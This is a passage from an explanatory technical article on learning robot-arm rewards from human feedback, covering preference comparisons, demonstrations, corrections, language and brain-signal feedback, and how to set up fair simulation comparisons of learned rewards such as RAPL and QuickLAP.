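Researchers can ask people which of two rollouts they prefer instead of writing reward terms. The policy produces the rollouts, and a program uses people's choices to adjust a reward model, usually a neural network that scores what happens in a rollout, until the preferred rollouts tend to have the higher return. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on this learned reward, and the cycle repeats with rollouts from the new policy.

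The Bradley-Terry model connects returns to choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns that the reward model gives two rollouts, the probability that the person prefers B is

$$P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\sigma\big(R(B)-R(A)\big)$$

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^{−x}) turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal returns give 0.5. The model allows for people who sometimes pick the worse rollout, and more often when the two are close. The loss for one answer is −log of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made, and training makes the average loss as small as possible.

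In an example with invented numbers, path A is short and passes close to the bottle, path B is longer and keeps clear of it, and the person prefers B. The current reward model gives A a return of −1.0 and B a return of −0.4. The difference is 0.6, so the model gives B a 0.65 probability of being preferred, and the loss is −ln 0.65, or about 0.44. If the person had picked A, the loss would have been 1.04. Training pushes B's return up and A's down. If B's return rose to −0.05 and A's fell to −1.35, the probability of B would be 0.79 and the loss 0.24.

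### One answer, two explanations

The person's answer doesn't reveal why B was better. Suppose that A takes 400 steps and comes within 2 cm of the bottle, while B takes 440 steps and stays 12 cm away. One reward model adds 0.06 for every centimetre of clearance. Another ignores the bottle and adds 0.015 for every step, as if the person liked long paths. Both put B ahead by 0.6, so both have the same loss on this answer. (Constants, chosen here to reproduce −1.0 and −0.4, cancel in the difference.)

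| Path | Steps | Clearance | Return if the person likes distance | Return if the person likes long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2 cm | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 440 | 12 cm | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 480 | 2 cm | −1.0 | 0.2 |

Clearance and length are confounded because they rise together in every path the person has seen, so more answers about pairs like A and B would not help separate them. The mistake of rewarding length would show only in training, where the arm might take long paths around the table and still brush past the bottle.

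Path C helps distinguish the two explanations. It makes a pointless loop over the empty side of the table and then passes close to the bottle. If the person likes distance, the model predicts that they will choose B over C with probability 0.65. If they like long paths, it predicts C with the same probability. Because people's answers are noisy in this model, somebody who began with even odds would be only 65% sure that the person likes distance after one answer of B, and would need five independent answers of B in a row to be 95% sure.

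C would not resolve every ambiguity. A person who likes distance and dislikes waiting, with weights of 0.1 per centimetre and −0.01 per step, would also prefer B to A by exactly 0.6. Comparing A with C, which differ only in length, would reveal the dislike of waiting. An experimenter who knows which features might be confounded can build such pairs. Relying on the policy to produce them is risky, because a policy that is getting better at the task is unlikely to make pointless loops.

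Comparisons also give little information. Each answer carries at most one bit and, as Kharyal and colleagues point out, doesn't show by how much one run is better or whether either is any good. When both runs are bad, a person can only call them equal. Kharyal and colleagues ask for ratings instead, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their program draws one run from each class, ranks the runs by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared gap between the ranks and the person's ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. In a study with people rating two simulated robot tasks, this did better than an earlier rating method, although the participants varied a lot. Ratings do not remove the confound, however, because the same two explanations remain possible when a person rates B "good" and A "bad".

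### Letting people name what they are comparing

A person could mark B as better at keeping clear and A as quicker. Torne and colleagues built Freeform Preference Learning on this idea. Annotators watch two videos of rollouts side by side and, for each of several criteria, say which is better or that they are equal. In a task where a robot arm moves toast from a tray to a plate, the annotators wrote the criteria themselves. They made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs of videos, under 41 labels that included speed, hygiene and damage to the toast. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three real-robot tasks, which were setting a table, folding shorts and putting a cube in a chosen bowl.

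A single reward model, built on a pretrained vision-language model, takes a video and the name of a criterion and outputs a score. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, summed over the criteria. Because the model reads the criterion as text, it can treat "speed" and "fast" as nearly the same criterion.

The policy then learns by imitation rather than by trial and error on the reward. For every recorded run, good or bad, the program adds the run's scores to the policy's text input, and the policy learns to reproduce the actions given those scores. At test time, a user enters high scores, and the policy produces the behaviour it learned to associate with them.

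Torne and colleagues tested each method with 20 rollouts per task on a real Franka arm. For the comparison methods, annotators gave only an overall preference, either on the same number of video pairs or on enough pairs to match the number of labels. Matching the number of labels for the shorts task would have cost too much, so they collected only some of the pairs needed.

| Success rate | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
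|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations and successful runs | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Overall preference, same pairs | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Overall preference, more pairs | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The paper's headline gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 0.75 and 0.37 in this table. The toast example shows why an overall preference can be so weak. One run used the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, and another used the spatula but dropped the toast. Annotators had no clear way to decide which run was better overall.

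The simulation results are more mixed. In a task with two objects to put away in the right order, Freeform Preference Learning succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a policy trained on as many overall preferences, a difference well within the error bars. A policy trained on Freeform Preference Learning's own reward model, but with the scores averaged into one number and a different training method, succeeded only 18% of the time. In that task, how the policy used the scores mattered much more than whether the criteria were separate. Separate criteria did help in another task, where the robot had seen slow demonstrations for both pegs but fast ones only for the left-hand peg. The policy trained with separate criteria learned to be fast on the right-hand peg too, placing the nut there in 253 steps on average, compared with 392 for the policy trained on as many overall preferences.

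Each label took annotators a little over half as long as an overall preference, because one viewing served several labels. Labelling a pair of videos on five criteria would take about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference. For the can, the extra labelling would separate distance and length from the first pair onwards, but it would not show how many seconds of delay the person would accept for ten more centimetres. Under Freeform Preference Learning, whoever enters the target scores makes that trade-off.

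### Demonstrations

A person can also show the robot what to do, for instance by guiding the arm by hand past the bottle. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward from such demonstrations. The maximum-entropy version starts with a list of features φ, such as path length and clearance, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights θ. It also assumes that people choose better paths more often, so that the probability of a path τ is proportional to e^{θ·φ(τ)}. For n demonstrations, the loss is

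$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta\cdot\phi(\tau_i)+\log Z(\theta),\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}$$

The first part falls when the demonstrated paths have high returns. The second rises when all the other paths do too, which stops the program from raising every return. At the minimum, the model's paths, weighted by their probability, have the same average features as the demonstrations. Of all the probability distributions with those averages, the model's has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds the fewest assumptions beyond the averages themselves. An arm could take too many paths to list, so programs estimate Z from a sample.

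With only two possible paths, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. A demonstration is like a comparison in which the person picks one path over all the others. If A, B and C from the table above were the only paths, a person who likes distance would demonstrate B with probability 0.48, and one who likes long paths would do so with probability 0.30. A single demonstration of B therefore favours the right explanation, that the person likes distance, by 1.6 to 1, even if nobody showed the person path C. The inference works only if the program includes paths like C among the alternatives.

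Giving demonstrations is more demanding for people than making comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues add that demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, that the robot has trouble outperforming its teacher, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, someone may guide the arm close to the bottle because their own wrist is steady, but want the robot to stay further away.

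### Asking about a neglected feature

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, examine another failure. Someone teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee concentrates on keeping it upright, and the cup passes a laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. In their version of the model, each feature has an attention level β_i next to its weight:

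$$P(\tau)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

If β_i is zero, any weight θ_i fits the demonstrations equally well.

Merker and colleagues look for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations, since those that people attend to should vary little. Their program compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator cares about the feature or ignores it, then picks the most probable set of neglected features. To avoid questions about irrelevant objects, they also had GPT-5.2, a language model, judge which features a typical person would consider necessary. The robot then states what it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. The final estimate relies mainly on the original demonstrations for the features that the person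 attended to, and on the new ones for the feature in question.

In simulation, a Jaco arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. Scripted demonstrators gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five more in which they attended perfectly to whatever the robot asked about. In most conditions, asking about the features the robot had detected as neglected recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones, and it performed almost as well as a version that knew the neglected features in advance.

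The results with people were less clear. Twelve participants guided a real Franka arm under three conditions: with no guidance, after seeing the robot carry out its current plan, and after the robot had named the feature. Naming the feature raised the learned reward's performance by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends on how the demonstrations are weighted. When the researchers counted all demonstrations equally, performance fell by 0.017 after an explanation, no better than in the other conditions. When they applied the special weighting in every condition, the conditions no longer differed significantly. An explanation seems to help mainly by identifying for the program what the new demonstrations are about.

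Participants reported about the same workload in every condition. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot's plan and two preferred no guidance. The explanation was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people showed a safe working distance and ended up closer than before, while others moved the arm as far away as they could. The study did not test the detection step with people, because the robot always named the right feature.

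The method would probably miss a feature that never varied. If the bottle stood in the same far corner in every demonstration, clearance would hardly change, and the program could wrongly treat that consistency as a sign that the demonstrator was being careful.

### Corrections by hand

A person can push the arm while it is moving. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, define a correction as a short stretch of movement that the person changes while the robot carries out its own plan. The program keeps the robot's original path and the corrected stretch. It trains a reward model to score the person's version above alternatives, which include small deformations of that version generated by the program. It then computes a new path from the learned reward by direct optimisation, since trial and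 error may be unsafe while somebody is holding the arm.

A correction shows where the problem was, which an overall comparison doesn't. But the person has to be within reach and react quickly enough, and a push changes several things at once. Pushing the can away from the bottle, for example, also lengthens its path and may tilt it. A program that measures only path length and height, not clearance, would have to interpret the push as a preference for a longer or higher path. Mehta and Losey avoid this by using a neural network that works from the robot's whole state. In their simulations and user study, it learned more accurately than existing methods, especially on tasks nobody had foreseen. However, the learned reward has no named weights. It is also unclear whether a person who doesn't push is satisfied or was too slow.

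When features are available, the kinds of feedback combine easily. If D, C and Q are the demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, the probability of the weights is

$$P(\theta\mid D,C,Q)\propto P(D\mid\theta)\,P(C\mid\theta)\,P(Q\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

This assumes that the three kinds of evidence are independent given the weights. If all three share a confound, for instance because the bottle always stood on the shortest route, the product will assign high probability to the wrong weights.

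### Sentences, and rewards that language models write

A person who says "stay further from the bottle" specifies both which feature of the robot's path to change and in which direction. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, turn such sentences into rewards. They first train a model on pairs of paths, each with a sentence describing the difference, such as "move faster", so that it represents paths as points and sentences as directions in the same space. When a person comments on a path, the model adds the sentence's direction to the path's point to get an imaginary improved path. The researchers apply the Bradley-Terry loss as if the person had preferred the imaginary path to the real one. They also assume that the person mentioned the most important improvement, so they rank the imaginary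 path above those that other sentences would have produced.

In studies with ten people each, in which a real robot picked up a spoon near a pan, this method raised participants' scores for the result by an average of 23.9% over pairwise comparisons and was 11.3% more time-efficient. The training sentences covered only the gripper's speed, its distance from the pan and its success with the spoon. If each sentence asks for more or less of one of these, there are six possible meanings, or about 2.6 bits per sentence. None of the six meanings would cover a complaint about noise.

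In simulation, Hirota and colleagues found that as a reward model learned from more comparisons, it got better at predicting preferences between ordinary pairs of paths, but the path it ranked highest got worse by the true reward. Reinforcement learning searches for the highest-scoring behaviour, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence that the trained policy will be good.

A language model can also write the reward as program code. In Srivastava, Wang and colleagues' *ROSETTA*, a person watches a simulated robot and types any request. One language model works out what the request refers to and plans the stages of the task, and another writes the code. If the request is to slow down, for example, the code subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeds 0.02. ROSETTA trains policies on several versions of the reward, and the person picks the best result. Over 116 requests in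 five simulated settings, the policies succeeded 87% of the time, and satisfaction among the people who made the requests was 86%. Roboticists who read the code scored its match with the requests at 78%. The study used GPT-4o and o1-mini, which OpenAI has since superseded, so current models may do better.

In that experiment, the robot succeeds if it reaches the goal in the generated code, which may not be the person's goal. Srivastava and colleagues also tested a version without the step that interprets the request. This version succeeded more often but satisfied people less, apparently because it often left the previous reward almost unchanged, and the robot could already do the old task.

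Torne and colleagues mention other work in which vision-language models make the comparisons instead of people. This saves people the viewing time, but the labels are then the model's predictions of what people prefer. If the model selects path B because of its length, the confound returns, and no person is viewing the comparisons to notice it.

### Reactions nobody gives on purpose

People also react without meaning to teach. A camera can pick up a frown or a wince, and electrodes on the scalp can pick up an error-related potential, the brain's response to noticing an error. Researchers first record people while known errors happen, then train a decoder to recognise the reaction. While the robot learns, the decoder's output becomes a penalty for whatever the robot did shortly before.

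The person only has to watch, though possibly while wearing sensors. The signal is noisy, but a robot can sometimes still learn from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decoder detects 80% of winces and falsely reports one in 20% of the moments without any, and that each report counts as a penalty of 1. If the watcher winces at every close pass and at no other time, the average penalty is 0.8 near the bottle and 0.2 elsewhere, and a learner with enough data will find the difference. Errors that depend on what the robot is doing are a more serious problem. If the decoder also responds whenever the arm speeds up, the robot will learn to move slowly. Even a perfect decoder would not identify what caused the wince, which might have been a door slamming behind the watcher.

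### Choosing a source

The table compares the sources by what people must provide, what one answer can convey, and what someone can check once the reward is trained.

| Source | Cost to people | Information in one answer | What one can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-specified formula | An engineer's time to write and retune it | None needed | Every term and weight |
| Overall comparison | Watching two runs | At most 1 bit | Scores on new runs |
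| Rating in three classes | Watching one run | At most 1.6 bits, including whether the run was any good | Scores on new runs |
| Comparison on five named criteria | Watching two runs and judging each criterion | At most 5 bits | A separate score for each criterion |
| Demonstration | Moving the arm through the task, about 15 to 17 seconds each in Merker and colleagues' study | A choice among all possible paths, much of it incidental | The weights, if the features have names |
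| Correction | Standing within reach and pushing in time | One stretch was worse than the person's version | The weights, if the features have names |
| Sentence | Watching one run and commenting | Usually one feature and a direction | Scores on new runs, or the code if a language model writes it |
| Face or brain reaction | Watching, perhaps with sensors on | A noisy sign that something was wrong | The decoder's accuracy on known events |

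For the can, it makes sense to start with words. A few people watch the robot take the short route and say what bothers them, and an engineer or a language model adds a clearance term to the formula. Words don't specify amounts well, so people should then compare pairs of routes in which extra clearance adds different numbers of seconds, and their choices set the term's weight. Demonstrations and corrections are more useful when people can show the movement they want but can't describe it, such as how to tilt a full cup. Facial and brain signals are most attractive for someone who can't easily speak, press a button or move the arm.

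A person can spot a missing clearance term in readable code or named weights before training starts. With a neural reward model, the experimenter has to look for the missing term by scoring constructed paths. Path C would be a good test, because a model that ranks it above B has learned to reward long paths.

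## Setting up a fair comparison in simulation

A reward that ranks test paths correctly can still lead to a poor policy. Experimenters therefore train one policy per reward in the same simulated scene and compare how the policies behave. The comparison is fair if the training runs differ only in the reward.

### Why carry a can past a bottle

Carrying an object past obstacles suits this comparison because a program can check success from the object's final position, but many paths succeed and people disagree about which they prefer. A task such as pressing a button leaves less room for preference.

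The obstacle also makes two parts of the reward conflict. In one task from *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026), two Franka arms hand over an object with an obstacle between them. Moving a gripper toward the object also moves it directly toward the obstacle, so a controller that always takes the best immediate step gets stuck. A policy has to accept some loss of progress to get around the obstacle.

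Because people disagree about how a robot should move, an experimenter can also run the same method with two scripted teachers, one programmed to favour ten centimetres of clearance and the other to favour only speed. If the two resulting policies take the same path, the feedback is not influencing the arm's path.

### Building the scene

Kim and colleagues built their scene by adapting robosuite's Lift task, in which a robot arm picks up a cube from a table. At least one obstacle has to be near the shortest route. Otherwise, people who like clearance also prefer that route, and every reward produces the same behaviour.

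Object positions should vary between episodes and come from the same distribution in every condition. If the bottle never moves, a policy can memorise one wide curve without using the bottle's position. Some arrangements should put the bottle far from the route, because a policy that has only learned to take long paths will make a detour there too. The experimenter should also reserve some arrangements for testing. Sebastián and colleagues trained their handover policy with one obstacle and tested it with up to four. They then varied the obstacle's size and shape and the object's type and pose one at a time, which shows which factor caused a failure.

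All policies need the same observations, which must include the obstacles. To compare rewards, an experimenter can give every policy the objects' exact positions from the simulator, even if the learned reward works from camera images. A policy then can't fail because it misread an image. The result is weaker evidence about a complete robot, which would have to find the bottle with its own cameras.

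The rule for ending an episode can change what a reward encourages. Suppose the arm loses 1 point per step until it delivers the can, and a collision loses it another 100 points and ends the episode. An arm that hasn't yet learned to deliver loses 1,000 points by trying until the time limit, but only 150 by hitting the bottle at step 50, so it will learn to hit the bottle. If the reward is instead positive on every step and delivery ends the episode, the arm can earn more by holding on to the can. Episodes of fixed length avoid both problems.

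Every condition should get the same budget of training steps and random seeds. *RDA* (2026), which uses language models to design rewards, gives its sparse-reward baseline the same computing budget as its own method. The experimenter should show the whole learning curve, since one reward may be ahead of another after 50 rounds of training but level with it after 200. Human feedback should have a budget too, preferably measured in hours. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024), Tian, Wu and colleagues needed about a day to collect 200 preference rankings for one task on a real robot.

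The experimenter also has to choose a source of feedback. A scripted teacher has the advantage that its reward is known.

### What each reward condition can show

If a policy trained with human feedback beats one trained on a sparse reward, the result shows that extra signal helps. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) makes this comparison for a seven-jointed arm among obstacles. It reports faster learning with decoded brain signals, but another informative signal might also have sped up learning.

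A sparse-reward baseline can also be too easy to beat. In *Deep Sensorimotor Control by Imitating Predictive Models of Human Motion* (2025), two existing methods failed with the sparse reward, and the researchers suspected that the type of optimisation both methods use was the cause. They reran both with a dense reward they had designed by hand, which gave the methods a fairer chance.

A dense reward is a harder baseline to beat than a sparse one. *RDA* treats the sparse reward as a lower bound on performance and the dense reward written by a benchmark's developers as an upper bound. But that upper bound applies only to the task as the developers understood it. If their formula has no clearance term, a policy that people prefer may well score lower.

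If experimenters build a dense reward from the same reference path they use to score every policy, a learned reward that performs as well shows only that it also led the arm to that path. Whether people like the path remains unknown unless someone asks them. Kim and colleagues' dense reward is based on closeness to an optimal path, and their evaluation measures closeness to a predefined expert path, apparently the same one.

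Rewards based on progress have a related weakness. *DenseReward* (2026) evaluates a learned reward model by how well it predicts task progress. The model's average error is 0.081, compared with about 0.29 for two general-purpose vision-language models. Accurate progress predictions are useful for teaching an arm to deliver the can, but the can makes progress on both routes, so a model could predict progress perfectly without accounting for clearance.

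With a scripted teacher, the experimenter can also train a policy on the teacher's own reward, often called the true or ground-truth reward. That policy is a useful reference point, but it isn't always an upper limit on performance. A learned reward that gives better guidance along the way may lead to the same behaviour sooner, or to better behaviour with the same amount of training.

### Controls that isolate the human information

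Besides conveying a person's judgments, human feedback changes the size of the rewards and adds noise, and either can affect training. So even if a policy trained with feedback outperforms one trained on a good dense reward, that doesn't show that the person's judgments caused the improvement.

The decoder and the two routes invented earlier make this concrete. The decoder reports an error, at a cost of 1 point, on 80% of close steps and 20% of others. The short route has 60 close steps out of 400, and the wide route has none out of 440. If the feedback stops when the can arrives, the added reward for each route is, on average:

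| Added reward | Short route | Wide route | Route it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real feedback | −116 | −88 | Wide |
| Same feedback, shuffled within each run | −116 | −88 | Wide |
| Same feedback, shuffled across all runs | −97 | −107 | Short |
| Constant penalty of the same average size | −97 | −107 | Short |
| Hand-written penalty of 1 per close step | −60 | 0 | Wide |

Shuffling the feedback keeps every value the decoder produced but breaks the link with what the arm was doing. If a policy trained on shuffled feedback does as well as one trained on the real feedback, the content of the feedback made no difference. As the table shows, the values must be shuffled across episodes, because shuffling within an episode leaves its total unchanged. An episode with many close steps would still have a lower return, so some of the human information would survive. For a reward model trained on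 comparisons, the equivalent control is to assign the answers at random before training.

A constant bonus or penalty removes the noise as well. In episodes of fixed length, it adds the same amount to every run, so it cannot favour either route. Any improvement must then come from its effect on training. If episodes end at delivery, it also rewards or punishes speed, as in the table. A difference between the constant and shuffled conditions would suggest that random variation in the reward matters by itself, perhaps by making the arm explore more.

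Comparing the learned reward with a hand-written clearance penalty tests whether the researchers needed to collect the feedback. If the penalty works as well, one sentence from a person, such as "keep it away from the bottle", might have been enough. If the learned reward does better with the people who gave the feedback, it probably includes something that the penalty leaves out. Perhaps they want more room around the cereal box, which topples easily, than around the lemon. The engineer has to choose the penalty's distance and weight without looking at the test scores, or this control becomes circular too.

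Unequal tuning can make an otherwise fair comparison unfair. The thesis version of Kim and colleagues' experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), tries feedback weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and gets the best returns at 0.7. It reports no similar search for the sparse and dense rewards. Searching raises the best measured result even when the settings are equally good. If three settings have the same true success rate, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the best of the three will on average look about 4 points better than it is. Every condition should therefore get the same number of tuning trials, and the experimenters should measure the chosen settings again with new seeds and, where people are involved, new participants.

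### RAPL: teaching a robot to avoid a zone

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, tested a method called Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning, or RAPL. They revised the paper in January 2024 and published an extended version that December. Their avoidance task is simpler than carrying a can. In X-Magical, a flat toy simulator, a robot pushes an object to a goal region, and a simulated person wants the robot and the object to stay out of an off-limits zone. The person's reward is

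$$r^*=-d_{\text{goal}}-2\cdot\mathbb{1}\left[d_{\text{zone}}<d_{\text{safety}}\right]$$

d_goal is the distance from the object to the goal, d_zone is its distance from the off-limits zone, and the bracket equals 1 when the object is closer to the zone than the safety distance and 0 otherwise. When the object is half a unit from the goal, the reward is −0.5 outside the safety distance and −2.5 within it. The formula measures only the object's distance from the zone, so the robot itself could enter without a penalty, although the stated preference covers both the robot and the object.

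A scripted teacher ranked 150 sets of three videos by this reward. RAPL uses the rankings to learn how to compare images, instead of learning a reward directly. It starts with ResNet-18, a network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and retrains its last layer, which turns each frame into a list of 32 numbers. The training makes these numbers more alike for videos that the teacher ranks as similar.

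The reward then comes from comparing the robot's run with a video of preferred behaviour, chosen as the closest of ten expert demonstrations. A technique called optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match the frames of the two videos. Each of the robot's frames earns

$$r(o_t)=-\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t),\phi(o^{+}_{t'})\big)\,\mu^{*}_{t,t'}$$

where φ is the retrained network, o_t is the robot's frame at time t, o⁺_t′ is a frame of the expert video, c is the distance between them, and μ* shows how much of one frame the program matched to the other. The better a run matches the expert video in the respects that the teacher's rankings brought out, the more reward it earns.

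The researchers compared RAPL with three alternatives:

- a policy trained on the true reward r*;
- a reward model that learned to turn images directly into a number, using the same 150 rankings;
- a reward based on temporal cycle-consistency (TCC), which learned from 500 demonstrations to match frames from the same stage of a task, and then rewarded the robot for approaching an image of the finished task.

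Every policy used the same learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, and received exact positions from the simulator. A run counted as successful only if it completed the task with a high true reward, which includes respecting the zone. Policies trained with RAPL and with the true reward both reached about 80% success across five random seeds. The direct reward model was competitive in the toy simulator, but RAPL did better.

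The TCC reward gave high scores to videos that the simulated person disliked because its network had learned only how far along the task was. An object that goes straight through the off-limits zone looks more like the finished task with every frame, so its reward keeps rising. In a second task, the person wanted two objects pushed together, but the robot earned reward for pushing just one of them to the goal because that made the scene look more finished. When the researchers removed the preference and asked only for completion, TCC and RAPL had similar final success rates.

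A policy trained with RAPL reached 70% success in the avoidance task after 10 rounds of training, while one trained on the true reward needed 100. Reaching 40%, apparently in the task of pushing objects together, took 100 rounds with RAPL and 150 with the true reward. If Tian and colleagues had stopped the avoidance experiment after 20 rounds, the learned reward would have looked much better than the reward it was meant to recover. One likely reason for RAPL's faster learning is that its reward draws on ten videos of good behaviour, while the true reward only scores the robot's current position. Giving both learners those videos would show how much of the difference in speed they explain.

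The true reward in this experiment is also a hand-written clearance penalty with exactly the right weight and distance. An engineer who had learned the rule from the person would have reached the same success rate without any rankings, though training would have taken longer.

In the experiments closer to real robotics, a simulated Franka arm pushed objects together to a goal on a table. With 150 rankings, RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as the true reward. None of the other rewards got much above 10% in the same number of rounds. Doubling the direct reward model's rankings to 300 helped only a little, and the model seemed to respond to the robot's arm and the background. RAPL needed surprisingly little feedback. According to the extended version by Tian and colleagues, it still succeeded about 65% of the time with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25.

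These arm experiments include a control close to shuffled feedback. The researchers kept RAPL's way of computing the reward but replaced its network with others that had never learned from the teacher's rankings. One was the same ResNet-18 before retraining, and another had trained further on images from the task. Both did badly, so neither the expert videos nor familiarity with the scene explains RAPL's success. Training on random rankings would have been a tighter test. The experiment is from 2023, so the failure of those networks is weak evidence about what current vision models can do.

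The simulated person gave the method some help that a real one could not. Tian and colleagues selected videos whose true rewards were spread roughly evenly from low to high, which requires already knowing the reward. A random set of early rollouts might contain hardly any good runs, and the method might learn less from 150 rankings of those.

### QuickLAP: a push and a few words

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a task much more like the one with the can. In robosuite, an arm picks up a red block in Zone A and carries it to Zone B, with a green block on the shortest route. Zone C lies to the side. When a scripted person pushes the arm away from the green block, the arm also moves closer to Zone C and further from its goal, so the push alone is ambiguous.

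The reward is a weighted sum of seven features, and the robot has to estimate the weights. The true weights are 25 for closeness to Zone B, 10 for clearance from the green block, 2 for general collision safety, 2 for clearance from Zone C, 1 for speed, 1 for staying away from joint limits, and 0 for keeping a standard height.

Each push comes with one of six utterances: "Avoid the obstacle", "Steer clear of there", "Move away!!", "AHH!", "Go left" or "Get away". A language model first marks which features the words refer to. A second call proposes a change in each weight and states how confident the model is. QuickLAP then updates the weight of feature i by

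$$\hat\theta_i\leftarrow\hat\theta_i+\frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i+\mu_i}{\Lambda_i\sigma_i^2+1}$$

ΔΦ_i is how much the push changed the feature, and μ_i is the language model's proposed change in weight. The variance σ_i² is large when that proposal is uncertain. A larger Λ_i keeps the weight closer to its old value, and Λ_i is small for features that the words refer to. Suppose the push raised clearance by 0.5, the language model's proposal is to add 2 to its weight, and Λ is 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weight rises by 1.86, close to the proposal. With a variance of 9, it rises by 0.65, closer to the 0.5 that the push alone would give.

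The robot uses the learned weights only while it transports the block. Fixed controllers handle the approach, grasp, lift, placement and release. This is a sensible way to isolate a preference about the path, because a clumsy grasp can't affect the result. The transport phase uses a planner instead of reinforcement learning. The planner repeatedly looks for the path with the highest estimated reward, so the experiment tests how well the program infers a reward, not whether a policy can learn from it.

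Abi Nader and colleagues compared four versions. They scaled the estimated and true weights to a common size and reported the mean squared difference, averaged over the six utterances:

| Version | Error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Push only | 0.1018 |
| Push, limited to the features that the words refer to | 0.1000 |
| Language model's proposal only | 0.0427 |
| Push and proposal together (full QuickLAP) | 0.0444 |

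On this task, words cut the error by a little more than half, less than the reduction of over 70% given in the paper's abstract. Nearly all of the gain came from the proposed change in the weights, and knowing which features the person meant hardly helped. Adding the push to the calculation brought no further improvement.

The name "language only" is slightly misleading. This version removes the push from the formula, but the language model's prompt still described how the push had changed each feature. The researchers found much larger errors without that information, since "AHH!" could refer to anything. The version therefore tests the formula and can't show that words alone are enough.

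The error in the weights is also a poor guide to what the arm would do. A robot with a weight of 25 for closeness to Zone B and 0 for everything else would ignore the green block completely. Yet its error would be about 0.022 if one scales both sets of weights to length one, or 0.031 if one scales them to add up to one. Both figures are lower than full QuickLAP's 0.0444. The weight for reaching the goal is so large that getting it right matters more to this score than getting the clearance right. Abi Nader and colleagues don't report success rates or clearance for this task, so the result shows better estimates of the weights but not whether the block took a better path.

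The researchers also tested the method with people. Twelve expert users corrected the simulated arm with a 3D mouse and their voice, and both versions that used the language model's proposal had lower errors than pushes alone. Fifteen non-experts then taught a simulated car. This time full QuickLAP had significantly lower error than the language-only version, and participants preferred it. They often said things like "move to the right lane", which corresponds to none of the car's features, and the push supplied the missing information. The scripted utterances had hidden this advantage. In both studies, however, the researchers first showed participants the behaviour they were supposed to teach, so the studies measured how well people could convey a preference they were given rather than one of their own.

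### What the researchers assumed in advance

Tian and colleagues needed 150 rankings and ten expert videos, while Abi Nader and colleagues needed a few pushes and sentences. This difference is weak evidence of which method is better, because the two teams gave their programs different amounts of information before any feedback arrived.

| Method | Features known in advance | Form of the reward known in advance | What the feedback had to supply |
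|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLAP | Yes, all seven | Yes, a weighted sum | The weights |
| RAPL | No | Yes, similarity to an expert video | Which visual differences matter |
| Direct reward model in RAPL's experiments | No | No, beyond one number per image | Both the features and how to score them |

The direct reward model, which had the most to learn, was the one that failed on the Franka arm with 150 rankings. Torne and colleagues take an intermediate approach, because their annotators name the criteria themselves as they watch.

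Each assumption can also be wrong. If the list of features for the can left out the bottle, QuickLAP would have no weight to change, however often someone said "keep away from the bottle." Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that features are often hard to specify in advance. RAPL could in principle learn clearance from rankings, but someone first has to produce ten videos in which the can takes the wide route, and those videos already largely contain the answer.

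A fair comparison has to account for the information each method receives. If one method receives a clearance feature, it should be compared with a hand-written penalty that uses the same feature. If another receives ten expert videos, the experimenters should also train a policy to imitate those videos without any rankings. Hand-designed baselines can be strong. In a search task that researchers have studied for decades, Sebastián and colleagues found that a simple hand-designed rule came close to the best possible result, and their learned method only equalled it. In the handover past an obstacle, where no such rule was available, the learned method did far better than the alternatives.

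## Measuring whether the behaviour matches what people want

After training, an experimenter has to summarise each policy's recorded rollouts in a few numbers. Several of the usual numbers can be perfect even when the arm carries the can past the bottle in a way the watcher dislikes.

### Success, collisions and clearance

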